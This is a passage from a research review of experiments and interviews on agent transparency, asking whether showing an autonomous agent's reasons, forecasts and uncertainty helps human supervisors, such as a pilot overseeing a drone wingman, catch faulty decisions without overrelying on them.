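The first four questions allow a fair comparison because all three groups had the information needed to answer them. The groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0% on these questions, so awareness did not rise with each level of transparency. An overall test found a significant difference (p = 0.014), which Boyce and colleagues treat as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise. But that result only means that the pattern of scores varied between groups, and no pair of groups differed significantly on any one question.

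The gains on the last three questions are large, but the status group had no zones on its map, so its correct answer was "I don't know". Its low scores suggest that participants often named a cause they could not have known. A pilot who sees only that her wingman has turned might do the same. Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to compare the groups on these questions. The gains mainly show that people can report a reason shown on their screen.

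Showing forecasts and uncertainty made no measurable difference to awareness. Twelve of the 15 people in the forecast group named the icons for current status as a useful part of the display, and none named the icons for predicted status.

Over the session, trust rose by 3.5 points in the zones group and fell by 1.9 in the status group and 1.4 in the forecast group, on a scale that runs up to 77. The pattern was significant (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly, and a second trust scale showed no such effect. The forecast group ended 7.4 points above the status group but had started 6.9 points above it. Workload did not differ significantly. Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is best treated as a pilot study because there were so few people per group.

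### Seeing what would happen next

Selkowitz and colleagues later ran a better test, summarised in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, in which every participant used four displays in varying order. Participants watched for threats around them while keeping track of the robot. When the robot met an obstacle, it chose a response by itself, such as taking another route. The simulation then paused for questions about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next. This is quite close to a wingman's departure, because the agent acted first and people then had to understand why.

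The basic display showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. A second added the main reason for the robot's actions, such as saving time. A third added predictions of how long the robot would take to arrive and what resources it would use. The fullest display also showed how uncertain the information was.

Adding the motive alone produced no reported gain in awareness. When the display also included predictions, participants understood the robot's reasons better than with the motive alone, and predicted its future state better than with either simpler display. These effects were moderate, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Awareness of the robot's current status was similar with all four displays.

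The forecast helped people understand the robot's reason. If a robot expects a detour to take ten extra minutes, for example, the forecast makes it clearer what the robot is giving up for safety. The basic display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so adding the motive may have helped little. For a wingman, this suggests showing the reason together with its expected result, such as how late the valley search will finish.

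Trust was also highest with predictions, and participants did not report a heavier workload. But they knew they would have to answer questions about the robot, and the pauses came when it met an obstacle, so they may have learned to check the display at those moments. A wingman's pilot has no such cue. Participants also could not overrule the robot, so the experiment tested their understanding, not whether they would have stopped a bad decision.

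### Choosing between an agent's plans

The IMPACT project, also run by the US Department of Defense, developed software that plans missions for several uncrewed vehicles at once. In its laboratory experiments, students defended a base with vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. Before each decision they received messages about patrols, vehicles and the commander's wishes, only some of which mattered. The software then recommended Plan A, which was sometimes the wrong choice, and offered Plan B as an alternative.

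In the first experiment, Mercado and colleagues compared three displays. The basic one named the vehicles and their tasks. The second added the software's reasons, such as the speed, coverage and capabilities of each vehicle. The third also warned of specific uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), the DST Group review mentioned earlier, reports the results. The figures for the basic display are calculated from the gains it gives. The last column shows P(accept a sound plan) − P(accept a faulty plan), the measure suggested earlier for a test of departures.

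| Display | Accepted sound plans | Rejected faulty plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

This is good evidence that the fuller displays helped people tell sound plans from faulty ones. Adding reasons significantly increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding uncertainty significantly increased correct rejections further, but the two-point rise in correct acceptances was not significant. Response times and workload did not differ between displays. Participants also trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, and here their decisions showed that the extra trust had not made them less critical.

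In the earlier example, the wingman leaves its route 20 times, four of them because of a fault. If the same rates applied there, the supervisor would be right about 14.4 times on average with the basic display, 16.6 with reasons, and 17.5 with both reasons and uncertainty. A supervisor who accepted every departure would be right 16 times but would miss all four faults, and one of those might lead to the loss of an aircraft.

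In Mercado's experiment, the software's recommendations could be wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. On a real aircraft, that information may be wrong too. If a wingman mistakes a switched-off radar for a broken one, the reason it gives will also be wrong, and reading it carefully may not help the pilot catch the error.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified screen and separated the forecasts from the uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but participants took significantly longer to respond with it and gave it the lowest usability rating. Bhaskara notes that the published account she reviewed lacked the statistics needed to judge the gain in performance.

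Later experiments on similar advice mostly support the same conclusion. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust, while feedback intended to calibrate people's trust did not improve accuracy. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites some earlier studies that found no benefit, and in one case transparency made people less accurate because they became more inclined to agree with the advice.

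### Why a departure is harder to judge than a proposal

In the IMPACT experiments, the software waited for participants to answer. They knew that a decision was due, what it concerned, and that Plan B was ready if they rejected Plan A.

When a wingman departs first and reports afterwards, the pilot has to notice the departure before she can judge it. Suppose, for illustration, she notices 60% of faulty departures in time to object, and then rejects them at the rates in Mercado's experiment. She would stop 33% of the faulty departures with the basic display (0.6 × 0.55) and 49% with the fullest display, which adds reasons and uncertainty (0.6 × 0.81). If an alert raised the share she noticed to 90%, she would stop 50% with the basic display (0.9 × 0.55), about as many as with the fullest display and no alert.

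The pilot also has to come up with her own alternative. She could tell the wingman to go back, but by then it will have used fuel and the gap in the valley search will have opened. At 900 kilometres per hour, it travels 5 kilometres for every 20 seconds she spends reading. The slower responses in the Stowers experiment would therefore matter more here than in a task where the vehicles wait.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a similar divide when they reviewed 17 experiments. In six, people responded to proposals; in five, they supervised a machine and could intervene; and in six, they only watched. Transparency generally helped people evaluate proposals without adding to their workload. The results were moderately positive for supervision and unclear for watching alone, partly because few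 of the watching experiments measured performance.

Only one of the experiments on proposals measured situation awareness, so it is hard to know whether the people who made better choices understood events better or just had a better summary of the two options.

A wingman could propose some departures before making them. If a teammate's radar fails but nobody is in immediate danger, the wingman could recommend an escort and wait 15 seconds for an answer. The IMPACT results would then apply more directly. When the wingman has to act at once, the squad robot is the better comparison.

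### When uncertainty helps

Mercado's participants rejected more faulty plans when the software displayed its uncertainty, but Selkowitz's participants understood the robot no better when it did the same. This may be because only Mercado's participants could act on the information. A warning about fog gave them a reason to doubt Plan A, and they could choose Plan B instead, whereas a faint halo around a hazard didn't change what Selkowitz's participants had to do. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains untested.

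The Stowers display also showed the software's assumptions. One message warned that the length of a search was uncertain and that the software had assumed the missing man would be found quickly. An operator with other information could correct that assumption. The equivalent message for a wingman might be "assuming Wingman Two's radar has failed", which the pilot could check with a single radio call.

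A general confidence rating such as "80% confident" gives the pilot less to check because it doesn't show which fact might be wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which transparent advice made decisions more accurate but information about the automation's confidence did not.

Displaying uncertainty seems to have little effect on trust. In the robot experiment, trust fell slightly when the display included uncertainty, but not significantly. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also report that trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Some of the same researchers worked on the robot and planning experiments, so this is probably not independent evidence.

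### How many studies measured awareness

Many experiments on transparency never measure situation awareness, even though designers often justify transparency by saying that it improves situation awareness. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review, only an experiment with the squad robot by Selkowitz and colleagues measured it. That experiment found gains in understanding and prediction.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe gains in awareness in five of the nine studies that measured it, out of 17 in total. Two of those five came from the same research group and another two had mixed results, so the evidence for gains is weaker than the count implies.

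Two results were mixed. In a simulated mission with a crewed helicopter and drones, transparency improved awareness when researchers stopped the simulation and asked questions (SAGAT), but not when participants rated themselves (SART). Licensed nuclear plant operators rated their awareness higher with transparency in only one of three experiments.

The nuclear experiments tested professional operators running a complex system. In the experiment that found a gain, a voice reported which equipment had failed and why. Operators rated their awareness higher with this than when the voice gave no cause or there was no voice. In another, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. With these screens, operators were no more aware of the plant's state and detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away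 from the plant. A separate screen for a wingman's reasons could distract a pilot from her own aircraft in the same way.

The review also includes an experiment with a simulated wingman that dealt with surface-to-air missiles. Participants, who only had to monitor the wingman, reported less mental workload when it communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors. The review reports no result for awareness, so the experiment does not show whether participants understood what the wingman was doing.

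Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies, have not settled whether transparency helps. Rajabiyazdi (2023) combined ten studies in *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* views the literature more favourably, citing a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues among its evidence. The two conclusions are compatible if transparency helps people decide whether to accept advice but helps less with other tasks.

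### Reasons or simply more information

All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared displays with different levels of transparency. In such experiments, the display that gives reasons usually also shows other additional facts, so any improvement could come from either. Researchers also differed greatly in what they counted as a reason.

| Experiment | What researchers added as reasons | What they added next |
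|---|---|---|
| Squad robot, 2015 | Hazard zones on the map | Predicted resources and uncertainty |
| Squad robot, later | The robot's main motive | Predictions, then uncertainty |
| IMPACT, first | Factors behind the recommended plan | Uncertainty |
| IMPACT, second | The weight given to each factor | Projected success, then uncertainty |

Knowing about a hazard zone would help someone walking through the area even without a robot, while knowing a motive such as "saving time" helps only with understanding the robot. If both improved test scores, it would be for different reasons.

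*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments at Tsinghua University in Beijing in which students worked with two kinds of agent. One recommended uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The other kept a ship on a set path and needed someone to take over if its readings became abnormal.

The first experiment, with 12 students, compared monitoring one agent at a time with monitoring two at once, keeping the total work the same. It did not vary transparency. With two agents at once, the average workload rating rose from 39.8 to 48.3, and the awareness rating fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Awareness was lowest when the two agents were of different kinds, which is relevant to a pilot who has to monitor both a wingman and her own aircraft's automation.

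In the second experiment, 22 students used both agents with and without the agents' reasoning on display. The figures below are averages across pairs of similar and different agents.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Difficulty keeping track of the agents | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct decisions | 74.5% | 82% |

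All four differences were significant, but the reasoning display also left participants with less to work out. Everyone saw the formulas for scoring the vehicles, but only the reasoning display showed the calculation. For the ship, it included an analysis of the abnormal values to help with the diagnosis. This help may have improved participants' performance whether or not they understood the agent better.

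The awareness result has a similar problem. SART's standard score is

understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention).

A display that makes the task easier lowers demand and raises the score, even if the person understands no more than before. Xu and colleagues did not ask questions with right and wrong answers about what was happening, so they could not rule this out.

Some experiments came closer to isolating the effect of giving a reason. The nuclear operators' ratings improved when a spoken report included the cause of a failure. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe a robot that announced what it had detected and which way it would turn. Adding "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve awareness, perhaps because anyone who heard about the obstacle could guess the purpose. In the convoy experiments, which mainly concern overreliance, adding the age of a report to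 the reason removed the reason's benefit. A useful reason therefore probably has to give the supervisor information she cannot already infer, in a form she can interpret quickly.

To separate the effects of reasons and forecasts, researchers would need four displays: basic, reasons only, forecasts only, and both. If awareness scores were 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% respectively, reasons would add 5 points and forecasts 15, whichever was added first. An experiment that added forecasts only to a display that already gave reasons would produce just the 50%, 55% and 70% scores, and could not show whether forecasts would work alone. The four displays would still differ in how much there was to read, so a fifth could add an equal amount of neutral information.

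This gap matters because Chen and colleagues suggested, when they introduced the SAT model, that a hurried operator might need only the action and its expected result. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a later experiment, let participants choose between low and high transparency for each decision, but the high setting added reasons and forecasts together, so participants could not choose to see the forecast alone.

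Adding forecasts does not always help, either. In a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviewed, participants guided soldiers and a robot to a destination. They used less fuel when they saw reasons than when they saw only the routes. They used more fuel when they also saw a prediction of total resource use than when they saw the reasons alone.

### What carries over to a cockpit

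When her wingman proposes a plan, a pilot should be able to use its reasons much as the IMPACT participants did, if the reasons are accurate and she has time to read them. The exact rates will not carry over to pilots, because they come from students choosing between two plans in a laboratory. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review also used people who were not experts in the task.

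Experts sometimes benefit from seeing an autonomous system's reasoning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload and Task Performance*, asked 34 professional navigators to interpret a system that steers ships away from collisions. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload. Van de Merwe takes this as support for showing people such reasoning. However, interpreting a display is simpler when the person isn't also flying an aircraft.

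The finding that transparency adds no workload is the hardest to apply to pilots, because many of the participants who reported no increase had little else to do. In one squad robot experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people looked longer at the display as it became more transparent, and a pilot who did the same would have less time to look at other things.

An experiment with 24 US Army aviators suggests that this can outweigh the benefit. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave the aviators several tasks at once, along with automation that could take over some of them. The display showed the automation's state and reasons in only half of the sessions. In some sessions the aviators chose when to hand over a task, while in others the automation took it over without their approval.

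The transparent display significantly increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and monitoring the system. They understood and predicted events better with the display that hid the automation's reasons. Letting them choose when to hand over work also improved their understanding, and it affected trust more than transparency did. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the details by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of flight.

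This result deserves considerable weight because the participants were trained aviators with other work to do. But the automation was helping them with their own tasks, which they already knew. A wingman makes decisions about events its pilot may not have seen, and if the display hides the reasons for those decisions, she could have no way to discover them. The meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that task type was the factor most strongly associated with awareness, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results from one task to another.

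The experiments therefore support using the compromise suggested earlier in a cockpit, where the wingman sends a short message about its new goal and gives details on request. They support it only if the message also gives the main reason for the change and the expected effect on the old task. None of the experiments tested this with a pilot who was flying her own aircraft when the wingman turned away.

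## Experiments on reasons, overreliance and wrong advice

A faulty wingman may give its pilot a plausible reason for leaving its route. The reason could help her notice the mistake or make her more willing to accept it. In the first IMPACT experiment, people caught more faulty plans when the software displayed its reasons. Other researchers who deliberately included wrong advice found much less benefit, and in one experiment most of the benefit disappeared when the message included one extra number.

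### Rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with a simulated convoy made up of the participant's own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a roadside bomb, fog or heavy traffic. Participants either accepted the detour or kept to the original route.

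Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and text messages from a commander confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. If the hazard had cleared, the original route was safe and the participant should have rejected the detour. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions, which tested their situation awareness.

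The first experiment had 60 participants, mostly around 21 years old, in three groups of 20. One group received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason, for example a possible roadside bomb. The third received the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours. The map showed hazards only on the current route, and participants had been told that the detour was at least as safe.

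| Average result, first experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Awareness, level 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
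| Awareness, level 2 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| Awareness, level 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Showing the reason cut acceptances of wrong suggestions by about two thirds (p = 0.001), but adding the age of the report more than doubled them from that lower level (p = 0.016). Nine people who saw only the reason never accepted a wrong suggestion, compared with six who also saw the age and two who saw neither. On the measure used earlier, P(accept a sound suggestion) − P(accept a faulty one), the group that saw only the reason scored 72 percentage points, the group that saw both scored 50, and the group that saw neither scored 39.

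Participants can't have learned much new from the reason, because all three groups could see the hazard icons. It probably helped by showing them what to check. Someone who read that RoboLeader was trying to avoid a bomb could look at the commander's messages, in the window directly below, to see whether the bomb was still there.

People who saw only the reason trusted RoboLeader least, although they made the best use of it. The difference in trust was significant only against the group that also saw the age (p = 0.029). Workload did not differ significantly, either in overall ratings or in eye measurements.

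Seeing the reason improved people's decisions but did not significantly improve their understanding (level 2). People who also saw the age scored significantly higher on awareness of their surroundings (level 1) than those who saw only the reason, and their forecasts were the most accurate on average. Yet they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues suspect that these people watched their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. A pilot could likewise score well on a general awareness test and still miss a bad departure.

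### When operators could see both routes

For the second experiment, Wright and colleagues recruited another 60 people and showed them hazards on both the current route and the detour. The reasons were also longer and listed every relevant hazard and the weight RoboLeader had given it.

| Average result, second experiment | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and age of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
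| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Awareness, level 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Awareness, level 2 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Awareness, level 3 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

This time the reasons made no significant difference to wrong acceptances, trust, awareness or overall workload ratings. But people who saw reasons had smaller pupils (p = 0.045), which can indicate less mental effort.

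Without reasons, participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but they also rejected over four times as many right ones. Correct decisions fell from 14.1 to 13.2 out of 18. The extra information about the routes seems to have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, without improving their judgment overall. The second task was also harder, because participants had to weigh the hazards of two routes against each other.

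An earlier dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), reports that people with more information rejected more suggestions, whatever reasons they saw. Wright concludes that such information may offset some of the harm done by confusing reasons. That seems fair if accepting a bad suggestion is much worse than rejecting a good one, but rejecting a wingman's good departure could leave a teammate without help.

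### Did ambiguity bring the overreliance back?

Wright and colleagues think people deferred to RoboLeader because the age of the report created ambiguity. A participant might not have known what to make of a four-hour-old report of a bomb, and the message didn't indicate when a report was too old to rely on. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure whether anyone found the message ambiguous.

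If the age had confused people, they might have felt more frustrated and rushed. Instead, average frustration was lower with the age (34.0) than with only the reason (48.5), and so was time pressure (45.8 compared with 61.8). Neither difference met the strict threshold that Wright and colleagues set because they were testing six scales, but both count against confusion and against the related suggestion that the extra detail overwhelmed people.

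The age may simply have made RoboLeader's message look better founded. A precise detail can be reassuring even if it doesn't affect whether the advice is right, and trust was highest in the group that saw the age. Chance may also have contributed, since each group had only 20 people and individual scores varied widely.

The second experiment gives little support to either explanation. Wrong acceptances were higher when the age was added, 1.50 compared with 0.90, but the difference was not significant. Wright and colleagues cite reduced performance and shorter decision times as signs that ambiguity again encouraged overreliance. However, people who saw the age made slightly more correct decisions, 13.4 compared with 13.3, and took the same time on average. They were faster only when they made mistakes, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.055).

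Decision time is hard to interpret. A quick answer may mean that someone accepted a suggestion without thinking, or that a good display made the answer obvious. In the first experiment, people who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, but they were also the fastest when they did accept one, taking 6.1 seconds on average.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving one group the age with a plain interpretation, such as "recent report", and another group an equally short detail that is clear but irrelevant, such as a report number. If ambiguity was the problem, neither addition should increase wrong acceptances much. If detail makes advice more persuasive, even the report number should increase them.

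### Choosing which uncrewed vehicle to send

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions. A program called the Recommender suggested which vehicle to choose, and its advice was wrong 25% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide and found out afterwards whether they were right.

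The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The map showed conditions, such as rain, that changed these values. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of the conditions it had taken into account.

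Participants could find the Recommender's mistakes by checking the fuller display against the map. If the program had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph. Some correct advice also contained harmless errors, so participants couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted an error.

The table gives the averages for the 64 students whose display did not include the Recommender's confidence in its advice.

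| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The reasons made people faster and more accurate overall, but almost all the improvement came from accepting correct advice. People caught hardly any more of the mistakes in the advice, even though the evidence was on the screen.

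Signal detection theory helps explain this by separating how well people tell right advice from wrong (d′) from their general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it (c). If H is the share of right advice they accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. With the averages in the table, d′ rises from 1.62 to 1.95 and c moves from −0.23 to −0.36. (Tatasciore and colleagues calculated both for each person, which gives slightly different values but the same pattern.)

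Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became readier to agree, and for wrong advice these effects nearly cancelled out. If participants had kept their original leaning of −0.23, the rise in d′ would have let them reject about 77% of the wrong advice and accept 89% of the right advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe similar results from two of their earlier experiments. They also cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

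In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, reasons helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program, but not from a highly reliable one. The researchers suspect that people examined the reasons less closely when the program was usually right. A wingman good enough for combat would presumably be usually right too.

Confidence ratings changed how much people relied on the advice, but did not make them better judges of it. Some of Tatasciore and colleagues' participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. At the lower rating, they rejected more of the wrong advice (74% compared with 64%) but accepted less of the right advice (87% compared with 91%). Confidence ratings helped more in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on pilots' decisions about aircraft icing, where those who saw up-to-date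 ratings accepted less wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct.

### Why the results differ

The Australian results resemble those of the second convoy experiment more than those of the first. In these two experiments, participants could see information about both options even without the program's reasons, and showing the reasons barely changed the share of wrong advice they rejected. That share rose from 83% to 85% in the second convoy experiment and from 72% to 73% in the Australian vehicle experiment. In the first convoy experiment, where participants knew little about the detour, it rose from 46% to 81%.

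The mistakes in the first convoy experiment were also easier to find than the Recommender's. A single message from the commander could show that a stated hazard was gone. To check the Recommender, a participant had to compare symbols and numbers across three graphs and the map. On each graph, a green border marked the vehicle the program recommended, and participants were probably tempted to rely on it.

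RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, more often than the Recommender, and its higher error rate may have kept people alert. In the first convoy experiment, people who were given no reasons already accepted 93% of the right suggestions, so there was little room for improvement except in catching wrong ones. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

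Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence that reasons can discourage checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants checked the advice less often and decided faster when transparency was higher. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it is one when the advice is right. On high-risk missions, participants checked more and rejected more wrong advice, but their workload was heavier. Telling a pilot what is at stake if the wingman is wrong might therefore prompt her to look more closely.

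People do not necessarily ask for more information when the stakes are high. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose the fuller display did so on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy. This is a weakness of giving a pilot details only when she asks, because a wrong but convincing reason gives her no cause to ask. A wingman that has taken on a risky task may need to show her the facts she should check without being asked.

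The same paper combined results from the group's vehicle experiments and found that, overall, greater transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. This is good evidence that reasons help people use this kind of advice, but weaker evidence that they help people catch mistakes, because accuracy can rise even if people catch no more of them.

### Too little time or attention to check

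A pilot may have only seconds to check a reason. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second limits. The shorter limit is severe because correct decisions in the similar 2024 experiment took 11 to 12 seconds on average, so many people would normally need longer.

Reasons still helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mainly by getting them to accept more of the right advice. They did not make up for the accuracy people lost under time pressure. In another of the group's experiments, reasons also did not offset the effect of a second task that people had to do without automation. A pilot supervising a wingman in combat is likely to face both time pressure and a second task.

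The convoy participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they had decided. This let them compare the reason with the commander's messages without handling their other tasks at the same time. The large benefit in the first experiment might therefore shrink for a pilot who has to keep flying.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency in a vehicle task. Reasons improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention.

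The convoy experiments found similar differences. In the first, people who were good at picturing objects in three dimensions made better route decisions than others when they saw only the reason. In the second, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were less prone to complacency caught more wrong suggestions, but only if they saw reasons. Military pilots may do better than the average student on such tests, but flying takes up some of the attention they would need to check the suggestions.

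### A plausible reason for a bad departure

An autonomous wingman might report that a radar has failed when Wingman Two has switched it off on purpose. A pilot who knows the radar was switched off can recognize the mistake from the wingman's stated reason, as was possible with RoboLeader's reason when the commander had already reported that a hazard had cleared.

Suppose the radar really has failed, but the wingman has overestimated its fuel and cannot both escort Wingman Two and get home. It reports, "Fuel sufficient for escort and return." To find the mistake, the pilot would have to calculate the fuel herself. This is closer to checking the Recommender's graphs, and the Australian results suggest that she would probably accept the departure about as readily as without the explanation, or more so.

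A third possibility is that the wingman's sensors have given it false information and the pilot has no other source. She would then be unable to check the wingman's reason, which might only make the departure look better justified. None of these experiments covers that case, because participants always had enough information on their screens to find the right answer.

Applying the rates from the experiments to the earlier example of 20 departures, four of them faulty, roughly illustrates what these differences might mean in practice.

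| Experiment and display | Correct decisions, out of 20 | Faulty departures accepted, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First convoy, no reason | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| First convoy, reason | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| First convoy, reason and age | 17.2 | 1.8 |
| Recommender, low transparency | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| Recommender, high transparency | 17.5 | 1.1 |

With the Recommender's rates, the fuller display leads to one more correct decision, but the pilot accepts just as many faulty departures. Testers who counted only correct decisions would conclude that the explanations had worked.

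A wingman's display could make faults easier to catch by putting independent evidence next to the reason. For example, it could show Wingman Two's own latest status report beside a message about its silent radar, much as the convoy display put the commander's messages below RoboLeader's. If that report read "radar off, as planned", the pilot could see the conflict without searching for it.

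## Design studies and interviews with pilots and drone operators

In the experiments on wrong advice, researchers chose what to display and measured how people used it. Designers often ask future users what they need, then build a prototype for them to try.

### What fighter pilots want to know

Researchers asked seven Swedish specialists to talk through an imagined reconnaissance mission in 2040. Four were experienced fighter pilots, one operated drones from the ground and two were experts on uncrewed aircraft. In the story, a pilot takes over a wingman from a ground station and sends it to look for suspicious ships, but then the radio link fails.

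The interviewees said that unless they could understand and predict the wingman's behaviour, they would not trust it and might control it themselves, which was extra work they did not want. The ground operator preferred to deal with it only at certain moments, such as when it had found a ship or changed its intentions, rather than monitor it constantly. His preference supports sending a short message whenever the wingman's goal changes.

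The interviewees disagreed about what to do if nobody could restore the link. Three of the pilots and the ground operator would continue the mission as long as the wingman kept to its search plan. The pilots would track it, probably by radar, and treat an irregular path as a sign of trouble. The two experts would want the wingman to abort and make a controlled landing or crash somewhere safe. The fourth pilot would consider destroying it to protect the information it carried.

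A wingman that left its search to help a teammate while out of contact would therefore look faulty to those three pilots, and it could not send them an explanation. The pilot would need to know before take-off when it might do this. Fighter pilots already brief contingency plans, so this would fit their habits.

The wingman also needs information about its pilot's top priority. The experts who wanted it to abort were concerned about people on the ground, while the fourth pilot was worried about secrets. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but they show that qualified people can respond to the same event in incompatible ways.

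*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* describes interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who compared their role with a developing machine to that of a parent. They would feel responsible for the machine's behaviour at that stage, and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, the same behaviour would probably lower their trust. They would want to understand how the machine had processed the situation before trusting it again, but they worried about whether they could, so a complete technical record might not help them much.

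A US Navy tactics instructor argues in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that pilots must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones.

### A cockpit display designed with pilots

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. The researchers work at the German Aerospace Center and developed the display with military pilots.

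Three bars beside a large map show the current plan's expected success, how well it meets the mission's objectives, and its risk. Icons below the bars cover tasks, timing, resources and the danger to the pilot, the drones and friendly forces. The icons are grey when all is well and turn yellow or red when something is wrong. The pilot can click on an icon for details.

In one example, the drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile battery appears near the runway. The planning software offers two new plans, and the pilot can compare their bars and icons side by side. The map shows which drone would attack which target under each plan.

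If a wingman left its valley to cover a teammate, the icon for tasks might turn red while the one for danger to friendly forces returned to grey. The pilot would see that leaving had set back the wingman's tasks and reduced the danger to friendly forces, but not what had prompted the wingman to leave.

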